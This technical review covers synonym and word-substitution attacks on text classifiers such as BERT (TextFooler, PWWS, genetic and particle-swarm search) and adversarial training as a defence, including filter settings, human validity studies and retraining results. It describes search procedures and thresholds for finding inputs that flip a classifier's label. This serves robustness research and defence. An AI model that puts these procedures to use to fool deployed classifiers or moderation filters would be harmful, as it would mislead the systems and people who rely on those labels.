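# Adversarial Training Against Synonym and Word-Substitution Attacks in Text Classifiers

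## Word-substitution attacks and adversarial training: the basics

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review. A word-substitution attack replaces words in the text with synonyms or near-neighbours until the classifier changes its label, although a reader would still give the text the same one. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) gives a typical example from a collection of one-sentence film reviews. The original review reads, "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The paper's attack, TextFooler, replaced "contrived" with "engineered", "situations" with "circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". The classifier, a small recurrent neural network, gave the two versions opposite labels, although both are clearly negative.

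The altered review is an adversarial example, a text that should keep its label but that the classifier gets wrong. Attackers can also misspell words, but Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* that a spell-checker easily catches this. A spell-checker won't flag a correctly spelled word that replaces another. The usual remedy is adversarial training, which means training the model on inputs altered to raise its loss (a measure of how wrong a prediction is) while keeping the original labels. Most of the defences that Goyal and colleagues review are forms of adversarial training. To train this way, a developer first needs an attack that produces the altered inputs.

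### The substitution set and the size of the search

The substitution set of a position is the list of words, including the original, that may appear there. *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2019) builds each set from the k nearest words within a distance δ of the original in a space of word vectors, with k = 10 and δ = 0.5. It uses counter-fitted embeddings, as do several attacks. These are word vectors adjusted so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart. Ordinary word vectors tend to put "good" near "bad" because the two appear in similar sentences. Even with this adjustment, the words in a substitution set may not preserve the original meaning.

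An attacker with unlimited time would try every combination of substitutes. If a text has N words and each has M substitutes, every position offers M + 1 choices, including the original word. Excluding the unaltered text, there are (M + 1)^N − 1 possible texts. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives this count. Texts in the collection that the review above comes from average 20 words. For N = 20 and M = 8, the count is 9^20 − 1, or about 1.2 × 10^19. A classifier that handled a million texts a second would need about 385,000 years to process them all.

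So attackers search, and accept that they may miss an adversarial example that exists. The attacks described here treat the classifier as a black box, submitting a text and receiving a confidence score for each label. The correct label's score guides the search, because the lower it falls, the closer the text is to being misclassified. Each submission is a query, and the query budget is the maximum number of queries an attack may make when attacking one text.

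### Greedy attacks: PWWS and TextFooler

A greedy attack ranks word positions by importance, then replaces the words one at a time, keeping the most damaging substitute. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) introduced one of the standard versions, PWWS, in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*.

1. For each word, PWWS looks up the synonyms in WordNet, a lexical database of English. If the word is a name, it adds a name of the same type (a place for a place) that is frequent in texts with other labels.
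2. It tries each candidate alone in the otherwise untouched text and keeps the one that most lowers the probability of the correct label. Call that drop ΔP.
3. It replaces the original word with an "unknown" marker and records how far the probability falls. This drop is the word's saliency, S.
4. It multiplies ΔP by a weight that it gets from the saliencies through a softmax, which divides e^S for the word by the sum of e^S over all words.
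5. It goes down the list from the highest product, making each swap in turn, until the label changes.

The saliency weight affects the ranking of words less than the attack's name suggests. Each saliency is the same starting probability minus a number between 0 and 1, so two saliencies in one text can differ by at most 1. The softmax can therefore weight one word at most e (about 2.7) times as heavily as another. When two words' ΔP values differ by more than that factor, ΔP alone determines which word ranks higher.

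TextFooler instead ranks words by deleting each one in turn and measuring how much the correct label's score drops. If the deletion alone flips the label, it adds the rise in the new label's score. It skips stop words such as "the" and "when". Starting with the most important word, it collects up to 50 neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.7. It discards those with a different part of speech and those that change the meaning of the whole sentence too much, as measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns sentences into vectors. If any remaining candidates flip the label, TextFooler uses the one among them that leaves the sentence closest to the original, and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves on to the next word.

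PWWS chooses all its substitutes in advance based on the original text, whereas TextFooler chooses each one based on the text as modified by earlier swaps. Neither revisits a word it has already changed. Both can miss a pair of swaps that would flip the label together but have no effect individually. In return, the search takes very few queries. For a text with 20 words and 8 substitutes per word, TextFooler needs at most 20 queries to rank the words and 160 to test the candidates.

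How much the ranking matters depends on what else the attacker may do. Jin and colleagues replaced the ranking with a random choice of words and held the share of changed words fixed. BERT, the pretrained language model from Google that most of this literature attacks, then kept 80.8% accuracy on news items, against 12.5% with the ranking. Yoo and colleagues let each search run until it succeeded or had changed every word it could, and there a random order did nearly as well in some settings. Against BERT on Yelp business reviews, with WordNet synonyms, random order succeeded on 53.9% of texts and deletion ranking on 54.3%. Both results would make sense if the ranking mainly reduces the number of words an attack has to change. The figures from Ren and colleagues also fit this explanation. Against a convolutional network on long film reviews, going through the words in reading order changed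 15.06% of them and reduced accuracy to 10.00%, while PWWS changed 3.81% and reduced it to 5.50%.

### The genetic attack

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, instead evolved a population of altered texts. Each mutation replaces one word, picked at random with a preference for words that have many neighbours. The attack finds the word's 8 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings, keeps the 4 that best fit the context according to a language model, and inserts the one that most raises the probability of the attacker's chosen wrong label.

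The attack creates a first generation of 60 mutated versions of the original text. It scores each member by the probability of the wrong label and stops if the best one fools the classifier. Otherwise, that member passes unchanged into the next generation. To fill the other 59 places, the attack selects pairs of parents with probability proportional to their scores. Crossover creates a child from each pair by taking the word at each position from either parent with equal probability, and the attack then mutates the child once. The attack stops after 20 generations without success.

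Unlike the greedy attacks, the genetic attack uses crossover, which can combine swaps from different candidate texts. On IMDB film reviews, the genetic attack fooled a recurrent network on 97% of the texts, changing 14.7% of the words on average. A greedy version of the mutation step, with no population, fooled it on 52% and changed 19% of the words. The comparison slightly favors the genetic attack, because the greedy baseline chose positions at random instead of ranking them.

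A fairer comparison gives every search the same substitution sets and constraints. Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler beat the genetic attack, but Yoo and colleagues objected that the two attacks used different filters on the altered texts, so the advantage could have come from a better search or a looser filter. They reran the searches under the same settings. The table gives their results for BERT on Yelp reviews, which average about 150 words.

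| Search | Success, counter-fitted neighbours | Queries per text | Success, WordNet synonyms | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, random order | 29.9% | 61 | 53.9% | 118 |
| Greedy, ranked by deletion (as in TextFooler) | 33.7% | 189 | 54.3% | 238 |
| Greedy, ranked as in PWWS | 35.3% | 259 | 58.2% | 395 |
| Genetic | 37.6% | 5,098 | 62.1% | 8,257 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 | 74.9% | 28,971 |

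The genetic attack's success rate is four to eight points higher than deletion ranking's, but it needs roughly 30 times the queries, a poor trade-off for someone who must attack thousands of training texts. With a third, looser source of substitutes, it succeeded less often than deletion ranking, at 89.3% against 91.9%. Beam search, which keeps the best 4 or 8 altered texts at each step instead of one, falls between deletion ranking and particle swarm in both success rate and number of queries, using 2,857 to 9,674 queries per text in the table's settings. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) still uses genetic search, building a framework called GAversary on the same cycle of selection, crossover and mutation.

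Three more attacks come up often enough to need a line each.

- BAE, by Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), asks BERT itself to fill in a masked word, and it can also insert new words, as *Breaking BERT* (2025) notes; only its replacements count as word substitution.
- BERT-Attack, which Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, introduced, also takes substitutes from a masked language model, but it handles words that BERT splits into pieces and caps the number of changes, according to the catalogue of attacks in Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), *TextAttack*.
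- PSO, the particle swarm attack of *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019), draws its substitutes from HowNet, a database that describes words by about 2,000 basic units of meaning, and crosses each candidate text with the best versions found so far.

### The training objective

Write S(x) for all the texts that the substitution sets allow for an input x, the original included. Write f for the classifier, θ for its parameters, y for the correct label and L for the loss. Adversarial training aims at this:

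```
minimise over θ:   average over (x, y) of  [ max over x' in S(x) of  L(f(x'; θ), y) ]
```

The inner part finds the allowed text on which the model's loss is highest. The outer part adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on that text. Madry and colleagues (2018) made this formulation standard for image classifiers, where the allowed changes are small shifts in pixel values. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, write it with small shifts in the word vectors instead of whole-word swaps. If the inner maximum were exact and the loss stayed low, no allowed substitution could make the model misclassify a training text.

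It is not exact, because the maximum runs over the same 10^19 texts that defeat exhaustive search. In practice an attack supplies one altered text x', and training minimises a sum:

```
L(f(x; θ), y)  +  α · L(f(x'; θ), y)
```

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean text, which keeps the model from losing accuracy on normal inputs as it learns to resist altered ones. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms, and α = 0 gives ordinary training. The usual loss for classifiers is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. If that probability is 0.95 on the clean text and 0.20 on the altered text, the losses are 0.05 and 1.61. With α = 1, nearly all of the loss that training tries to reduce comes from the altered text.

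Attacks can approximate the inner maximum because lowering the probability of the correct label raises the loss, but their search may miss the text with the highest loss. PWWS and TextFooler also stop as soon as the predicted label changes. With two labels, a text just past that point has a loss of only about 0.69, while another allowed text might reach 3 or 4. A model can therefore have a low training loss on the texts one attack finds and still have a high loss elsewhere in S(x).

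### Three measures and how to convert them

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that the model classifies correctly. Attacked accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a named attack has tried to change the output. Attack success rate is the share of attacked texts on which the attack turns the output into a wrong one. Attackers usually leave alone the texts that the model already gets wrong, so the success rate normally counts only those it got right at first. In that case:

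```
attacked accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)
attack success rate = 1 − attacked accuracy / clean accuracy
```

In Li and colleagues' benchmark, BERT has a clean accuracy of 94.5% on AG News, a set of short news items, and TextFooler has a success rate of 79.6% against it. The formula gives an attacked accuracy of 94.5% × (1 − 0.796) = 19.3%, and the reported figure is 19.1%. The gap probably comes from sampling, because Li and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the whole test set but ran the attacks on 1,000 random texts from it. The figures agree if BERT classified about 936 of those texts correctly.

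The same arithmetic can show which denominator someone used for the success rate. If the rate had covered all 1,000 texts, including those the model misclassified before the attack, attacked accuracy would be 94.5 − 79.6 = 14.9%, far from the reported figure.

Attack success rate alone can make the worse of two models look better. A model with 60% clean accuracy and a 50% attack success rate still classifies 30% of test texts correctly under attack. A model with 90% clean accuracy classifies 36% correctly, even though the attack succeeds against it more often, at 60%. Accuracy under attack is also hard to interpret without the attack's settings. Jin and colleagues also ran TextFooler against BERT on AG News, and accuracy fell to 12.5%, compared with 19.1% in the benchmark. The benchmark limited queries and capped changed words at 30% of the text, while TextFooler as first published had no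 cap on changed words.

### The datasets, and what text length does

IMDB contains 50,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative, half for training and half for testing. The reviews average 200 to 230 words in most counts. AG News has 120,000 training and 7,600 test items in four topics (world, sports, business, and science and technology), with about 43 words each. Ren and colleagues list 278.6 words for AG News, which looks more like a count of characters. SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, has some 570,000 pairs of sentences, and the model must classify each pair by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The second sentence, called the hypothesis, averages 8 or 9 words, and Alzantot and colleagues let their attack change only the hypothesis.

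Longer texts are generally easier to attack, because each extra word multiplies the number of possible altered texts by M + 1. A limit on the share of changed words also allows more changes in a long text. The benchmark allowed changes to 10% of the words on IMDB and 30% on AG News, or about 20 words in an average film review and 13 in a news item. Under those limits, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy to 10.3% on IMDB and 19.1% on AG News, and Li and colleagues tentatively attributed the difference to length. Alzantot and colleagues gave the same reason for their lower success rate on SNLI, 70% against 97% on IMDB. They allowed changes to a quarter of the words in the SNLI hypothesis, or two words in a nine-word hypothesis.

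Jin and colleagues' results for TextFooler against BERT fit this less well. The third column of the table gives the count from the formula above with M = 8, and MR is the collection of one-sentence reviews.

| Dataset | Average words | Altered texts | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Share of words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (hypothesis) | 8 | 4.3 × 10^7 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% |
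| MR | 20 | 1.2 × 10^19 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
| AG News | 43 | 1.1 × 10^41 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% |
| IMDB | 215 | 1.5 × 10^205 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |

Here classifiers do worst on the shortest texts. Longer texts instead let the attacker change a smaller share of the words, as the last column shows. TextFooler needed to change only 6.1% of an IMDB review, though at 215 words that is still about 13 words, compared with one or two in an SNLI hypothesis. The task also matters. In SNLI, a single noun can determine whether one sentence follows from another, and Jin and colleagues concede that a swap such as "girl" for "kid" changes the correct answer, so some of the changed predictions may not be errors. TextFooler also considers up to 50 candidates per word, while the genetic attack keeps 4. With 50 substitutes at each position, even an eight-word hypothesis has about 4.6 × 10^13 altered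 versions.

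## Deciding which word substitutions the classifier must withstand

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to give one label to every text in S(x). The choice of substitution sets therefore determines which differences the classifier learns to ignore. An unsuitable substitute does disproportionate harm because attacks pick the most damaging word in the set, which is often one that changes the meaning. If the set for "good" contains nine synonyms and "bad", a greedy attack on a favourable film review will probably choose "bad".

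### Where the substitutes come from

The counter-fitted neighbours that TextFooler and the genetic attack use rarely include antonyms, but they do include many loosely related words. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) lists the 30 nearest neighbours of "team", which include "task", "appliance" and "computers". Some neighbours reverse a reviewer's verdict even though no dictionary lists them as antonyms. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which TextFooler changed a reviewer's description of a film from "hardly memorable" to "just memorable".

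WordNet lists real synonyms, but it lists them for every sense of a word, and PWWS pools them all. In the review "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and its only synonym in that sense is "commend". The sense "push for something" adds "urge" and "advocate", which don't fit. Chiang and Lee checked 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in AG News items. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense, while 75.4% belonged to another sense, such as "lineage" for the "blood" that a scientist analysed. (Their appendix, which counts more words as fitting no category, has 16.2% and 73.2%.)

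The particle swarm attack replaces a word with another that has the same sememes, which are HowNet's units of meaning. Words with the same sememes can still differ in the one respect that determines the label. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) ran this attack on a review that called a film "one of the dullest movies", and the attack replaced "dullest" with "deepest".

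A masked language model proposes words that fit the surrounding text, and opposites often fit equally well. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), BERT-Attack changed "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery", which is fluent but means the reverse. Given the same sentence, TextFooler replaced "model" with "paragon", a synonym for a different sense of the word.

Chiang and Lee also used WordNet to sort the 30 candidates that three of these methods offer for a word. The table gives the average number of each kind for words that TextFooler had replaced in AG News.

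| Source | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Antonym | Other form of the same word | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted neighbours | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, original word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, original word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

The last column overstates the problem somewhat, because WordNet omits many acceptable near-synonyms and Chiang and Lee did not ask people to rate the words. They counted about 9% of TextFooler's replacements against BERT on AG News as either synonyms, in any sense of the original word, or other forms of it. In another study, described below, people who rated TextFooler's replacements accepted 24%. Both figures are still low, so the quality of a substitution set depends heavily on what the filters remove.

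### What the filters remove

Five kinds of filter are common, and some attacks add a grammar checker. To see how they differ, suppose the candidates to replace "recommend" in "I highly recommend it" are "commend", the wrong-sense "urge", the wrongly inflected "recommends", the noun "recommendation", and "doubt", which a masked language model could well propose. The outcomes for the two similarity filters are what we would expect from Chiang and Lee's average results.

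| Filter | Removes | Admits |
|---|---|---|
| Same part of speech | "recommendation" | "commend", "urge", "recommends", "doubt" |
| Minimum word similarity | "doubt" | "commend", "urge", "recommends" |
| Minimum sentence similarity | often nothing | possibly all five |
| Language-model fit | "recommends", "recommendation" | "doubt", and "commend" if the threshold is loose |
| Cap on the share of words changed | every candidate at 10%, since one word in four is 25% | any one candidate at 30% |

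Both similarity filters use the cosine similarity between vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. To test the word filter, Chiang and Lee measured how well it separates right-sense synonyms from each kind of bad candidate, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.980 against antonyms and at least 0.900 against random words, but 0.627 against synonyms in the wrong sense. It scored 0.433, below chance, against other forms of the same word, so raising the threshold tends to keep forms like "recommends" and remove synonyms like "commend".

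Sentence similarity is less effective at distinguishing valid substitutions from invalid ones. Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words in a news item with random frequent words, and the Universal Sentence Encoder still gave a similarity of roughly 0.80 or more. Attacks often set the minimum similarity around 0.85 or lower. Antonyms lowered the score about as much as synonyms did. Two smaller encoders trained on human similarity ratings were better at separating antonyms from synonyms, though the one that A2T uses still confused right and wrong word senses.

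The choice of reference text, which each altered text is compared with, matters as much as the threshold. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, report that TextFooler compares each altered text with the previous version instead of the original. Many small changes can then add up to a large one and still pass the filter. When they made every comparison with the original, at the same thresholds, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on short Yelp reviews. Chiang and Lee list the original as TextFooler's reference text, so anyone who uses the attack should check which text their code uses. The word threshold also varies, since both studies give 0.5 for TextFooler while Jin and colleagues described 0.7.

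### Meaning and label in human studies

Most attack papers include a small human check. *Q-FAKER* (2025), for example, used four evaluators. The wording of the question can make such checks too favourable. Morris and colleagues point out that people call two passages "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ, so they asked ten people per text whether the changes "preserve the original meaning", on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, both below 4 ("agree").

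Hauser and colleagues collected ratings of single replacements, 100 per attack, each shown within an 11-word stretch of text. Five people rated each one from 1 to 7. The share rated above 5, or "somewhat agree" that the meaning survives, was 24% for TextFooler, 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE. Few successful attacks change only one word, so Hauser and colleagues estimated how often every replacement in a text would be acceptable:

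```
share of valid attacks  ≈  sum over i of  p(i) · v^i
```

Here p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words, and v is the share of acceptable replacements. With v = 0.24, an attack that changes two words is valid 5.8% of the time, and one that changes three words is valid 1.4% of the time. The estimated share of valid attacks is about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. The widely cited finding that 96% to 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning comes from these estimates, not from ratings of complete texts.

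The formula treats the replacements in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes the estimate too high, partly because readers become stricter as changes accumulate. But it could also make the estimate too low. Some texts probably have many good synonyms and others none, which raises the share of texts in which every replacement is acceptable. If v were 0.48 in half the texts and 0 in the rest, the average would still be 0.24, but 11.5% of two-word attacks would be valid, twice the formula's figure.

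A substitution can change a text's meaning without changing its correct label, and the classifier only has to get the label right. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to label film and business reviews as positive or negative. The reviews included successful adversarial examples from nine attacks. Participants correctly labelled 88.8% of the unaltered texts and 71.9% of the altered ones. Mozes and colleagues ran four attacks on 170 IMDB reviews and had a separate group rate the sentiment of the results. The table shows these label checks alongside the meaning ratings from Hauser and colleagues.

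| Attack | Source of substitutes | Single replacements that keep the meaning (Hauser) | Correct label (Dyrmishi) | Correct label (Mozes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted | 24% | 85.9% | 93% |
| Genetic (faster version) | Counter-fitted | – | 84.2% | 86% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 13% | 74.8% | – |
| Particle swarm | HowNet | – | 63.5% | 82% |
| BERT-Attack | Masked language model | 7% | 71.1% | – |
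| BAE | Masked language model | 3% | 55.4% | 82% |

The two label studies agree that counter-fitted neighbours are the safest of these sources, but they disagree sharply about BAE. This may be partly because Mozes and colleagues averaged several ratings per review and dropped 80 texts whose average was exactly neutral, which removed the most doubtful cases. IMDB reviews are also long, so one wrong word rarely changes how a reader judges them. For example, the review in which "dullest" became "deepest" still got the most negative rating possible.

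Human attackers did no better. When Mozes and colleagues asked people to fool the classifier by hand while keeping the sentiment, other readers found that only 58% of the successful attempts had kept it. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports even worse results for an automated attack. Evaluators judged that 7% of a sample of altered fact-checking texts kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. The paper attributes much of the changed meaning to substitutes from a masked language model. The attack also deletes words, which probably explains many of the nonsensical texts.

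### Does training on these examples teach an error?

If most adversarial examples deserve a new label, a classifier that changes its answer on them is right, and attacked accuracy understates its robustness. Training on them with the old label would also teach the classifier something false. Morris and colleagues give an example in which TextFooler replaced "riveting" with "baffling" in a film review. Training on that review with its original label would teach the classifier that "baffling" is praise.

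How much the measured weakness shrinks depends on the standard an altered text must meet. TextFooler succeeded on 99.4% of the reviews that Mozes and colleagues attacked, and 93% of the results kept their label, so about 92% of the attacks exposed a real error. The same calculation for BAE gives 35%, down from 43%. But if every replacement must keep the meaning, the 4% estimate reduces TextFooler's 85% success rate on AG News to about 3%. The case that BERT is robust therefore relies on the stricter standard. For sentiment, keeping the label is the more relevant standard, and the classifiers remain weak by it. Natural language inference allows less change in meaning, as the swap of "girl" for "kid" showed.

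Discarding bad examples after an attack also underestimates how often an attacker could succeed by searching only for good ones. Morris and colleagues built such an attack, TFAdjusted, by tightening TextFooler's filters until people agreed that the meaning survived. This required a word similarity of at least 0.9, a sentence similarity of at least 0.98 and a grammar checker, LanguageTool. Average ratings for preserving meaning rose to 4.06 on IMDB, 3.94 on Yelp and 4.18 on MR. Success against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB, from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp and from 86.6% to 10.6% on MR. The word-similarity threshold caused most of this drop. Without it, success rates returned to between 52.9% and 87.1%, while removing the grammar checker raised them by about one percentage point at most.

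Some attacks survive strict filters. In one, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" switched BERT's prediction to positive. Chiang and Lee object that many surviving attacks are ungrammatical inflections that the grammar checker misses. When they put about 4.4 wrong verb forms into each of 1,039 correct news items, LanguageTool reported fewer than one error per item. Their objection is a reason not to call these attacks synonym substitutions, but a reader would still give the "films" sentence the same label, and a classifier should too.

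Strict filters also reject good substitutions. Hauser and colleagues found that people accepted some replacements that scored well below the thresholds of Morris and colleagues. TextFooler fooled BERT by changing "passable" to "presentable" in "a passable date film", which seems a fair test, but TFAdjusted could not make that change. A low success rate under strict filters therefore does not prove that a classifier handles all reasonable synonyms.

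Evidence that mislabelled examples damage training is weaker. BERT's clean accuracy fell slightly when Morris and colleagues added 7,382 TextFooler examples to MR's 9,595 training reviews, and rose slightly when they added 825 TFAdjusted examples instead. Either the number of examples or their quality could explain the difference. Hauser and colleagues trained BERT on texts in which they had replaced up to 40% of the words with loose neighbours (word similarity above 0.5), keeping the original labels. Clean accuracy moved from 94.6% to 94.8% on AG News and from 97.3% to 97.1% on Yelp, while TextFooler's success rate fell to 52.4% on AG News and 29.8% on Yelp.

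Neither experiment could detect the most likely harm, which is that the classifier learns to ignore the difference between words like "riveting" and "baffling." Such a classifier can still do well on ordinary reviews, because they contain many other clues. Detecting the harm would require texts in which a single substitution changes the correct label, and a count of how often the classifier's prediction changes to match.

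### Setting the filters before training

A developer can settle most of these questions for a particular task with a few hundred labelled texts.

1. Run the intended attack with loose filters and sample from its successful outputs, not from the candidate lists, because the attack favours the most damaging words. Spread the sample over several bands of word similarity.
2. Show people each altered text without the original and ask for its label. Mix in unaltered texts to measure ordinary disagreement. Hauser and colleagues also included pairs with obvious answers, such as "sofa" and "couch", to catch careless raters.
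3. Then show the original and altered texts together, with the changes highlighted, and ask whether the meaning survives. This helps to explain why a label changed.
4. Compare label agreement in each band with agreement on the unaltered texts. With 100 texts in a band and 90% agreement, the margin of error is about 6 points; with 400 it is about 3.
5. Raise the word threshold until the gap is acceptable. Make every sentence comparison with the original text, and restrict WordNet synonyms to the right sense.
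6. Sample complete texts again under the new filters, because small risks accumulate. If each replacement is 99% likely to keep the label, independently of the others, a review with 13 replacements keeps it 88% of the time.
7. Set aside the substitutions that people relabelled. With their new labels, they can test whether the trained classifier has become too insensitive.

Automatic judges can extend the sample, but they need checking against the human labels first. In *D-Judge* (2026), an entailment model, which tests whether each text follows from the other, matched human judgements better than embedding similarity did, although the test used 100 rewritten chatbot answers instead of word swaps. *perturber* (2026) combines a language-model judge with a measure of how many characters changed, so that passing near-identical texts doesn't count in the judge's favour. Single-word swaps are a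 hard case for such a judge because they produce near-identical texts by design. In *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), a pair of language-model judges rejected half of the edits that were correct by human labels. One of the two alone also accepted 58% to 68% of edits that deliberately changed the strength of an opinion. Requiring both to agree cut that to 18% or less. A strict pair of judges suits the selection of training substitutes, where losing good candidates does less harm than admitting bad ones.

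## Retraining on examples from greedy and genetic attacks

The simplest way to use an attack for training is to run it once against a trained classifier, add the texts it finds to the training set, and retrain. This procedure, called offline augmentation, works with any classifier and any attack because it changes only the training data.

1. Train a classifier on the ordinary training set.
2. Run the attack on training texts that the classifier labels correctly. Test texts must stay out of this step, because a classifier that trained on altered versions of them would have an unfair advantage in the test.
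3. Keep the altered texts that change the prediction, and give each one the label of the text it came from.
4. Train on the original texts and the new ones together.

### How many examples, and how much weight

The number of texts to attack depends largely on computing time. Alzantot and colleagues needed 43.5 seconds on one graphics card for each successful genetic attack on an IMDB review. At that speed, 1,000 examples take about 12 hours, and attacking all 25,000 training reviews would take nearly 13 days. In *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) varied the share of texts they attacked from 25% to 100% on SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews. Larger shares did not reliably make the classifier more robust.

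In step 4, a developer can retrain the classifier from scratch or continue training the existing one. Alzantot et al. and Jin et al. both retrained from scratch, which for BERT presumably means returning to the pretrained weights. Continuing takes less compute, but the classifier starts from the weights that the attack has just exploited.

Unless the developer weights the new texts, their influence on training depends on how many there are. A thousand examples added to IMDB's training reviews make up 3.8% of the enlarged set, and 4,000 make up 13.8%. Much larger shares can do harm. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026), a small question-answering model did best when 10% or 20% of its training examples were adversarial, and its performance collapsed at 30% and above. The paper attributes this to the model learning the peculiarities of one attack. That attack adds distracting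 sentences instead of swapping words, so the same shares may not suit synonym attacks.

The training routine in Morris and colleagues' TextAttack library starts with clean texts, then replaces them all with altered ones, which it regenerates periodically. After 20 passes through the data with TextFooler, a recurrent network trained on 3,000 SST-2 sentences had a clean accuracy of 61.9%, down from 77.3%, compared with about 50% for guessing between the two labels.

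### What the attack papers found

Alzantot and colleagues generated 1,000 examples with the genetic attack, added them to the IMDB training set and retrained their recurrent network. The retrained network classified nearly all of the added examples correctly, but it was no more robust on the test set than the original. They say robustness did not improve because the attack's changes are too diverse for the network to learn from a sample. They call the experiment preliminary and give no figures for robustness.

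Ren and colleagues had a more encouraging result with PWWS. They added up to 4,000 examples to the IMDB training set of a convolutional network. Clean accuracy rose, and accuracy on adversarial examples kept rising as they added more. They show the gains only in graphs. The test examples came from several attacks, but all of these took their synonyms from WordNet, so the experiment gives little evidence about other kinds of substitute.

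Jin and colleagues added the TextFooler examples that had fooled BERT to its training data, retrained it and ran TextFooler again. Accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. TextFooler also had to change more words, 21.0% instead of 16.7% on MR. They don't report the retrained model's clean accuracy, but if it stayed the same, the attack success rate on MR fell only from 86.6% to 78.3%. They didn't test the retrained model against any other attack.

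*Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitutions Without Performance Sacrifice* (2021) later reported a larger gain against the same attack. Adversarial training alone raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 16.9% to 34.6% on MR and from 39.8% to 48.8% on SST-2, while lowering clean accuracy by about half a point. TextFooler still fooled the MR classifier on most of the texts it had classified correctly.

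### A new random seed can look like a defence

Jin and colleagues ran a new attack on the retrained model, whereas Ren and colleagues, according to Si and colleagues, tested theirs on examples generated against the original model. To find out how much this difference matters, Si and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on IMDB, attacked it with TextFooler and saved the adversarial examples. They then fine-tuned BERT again on the same data with a different random seed and no defence. The first model classified 3.5% of the saved test examples correctly, and the second 76.6%. The second model's accuracy was 1.6% when TextFooler attacked it directly.

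Part of the reason is probably that TextFooler stops at the first label change, which leaves many of its examples just across the old model's decision boundary, where a slightly different boundary would classify them correctly. Jin and colleagues saw a similar effect between architectures when a convolutional network correctly classified 84.1% of the IMDB examples that had fooled BERT. The rising accuracy in Ren and colleagues' graphs may therefore have little to do with robustness, though a new seed alone would not explain why accuracy kept rising as they added more examples. Near-perfect accuracy on the added training examples, as in Alzantot and colleagues' experiment, is even weaker evidence of robustness.

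Even with a fresh attack, results vary with the seed. Si and colleagues fine-tuned three undefended copies of RoBERTa, a model with BERT's architecture and more extensive pretraining, on IMDB. Their accuracies under PWWS were 16.0%, 27.5% and 17.2%. Retraining also introduces random variation, so a gain of a few points from one run could be luck. The seven-point gain that Jin and colleagues report on MR is probably real, because BERT's accuracy under TextFooler varied by less than three points between seeds in the same study.

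### Gains against one attack and losses against another

Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, tested whether the benefit carries over to other searches. They retrained BERT on IMDB with offline TextFooler examples, then ran four attacks with the same substitution set and 2,000-query budget. One attack, BFF, is a best-first search that can return to altered texts it passed over earlier. Another tries random combinations of allowed words. The figures are averages over three runs.

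| Attack used in the test | Undefended BERT | After offline TextFooler training |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 70.2% | 77.5% |
| Genetic | 54.1% | 56.7% |
| BFF | 49.9% | 52.5% |
| Random combinations | 73.1% | 67.7% |

The 7.3-point gain against TextFooler is nearly three times the gain against the genetic attack or BFF, and the retrained model does worse against random combinations. Testing only with TextFooler would therefore overstate the improvement, because most of it does not carry over to the stronger searches.

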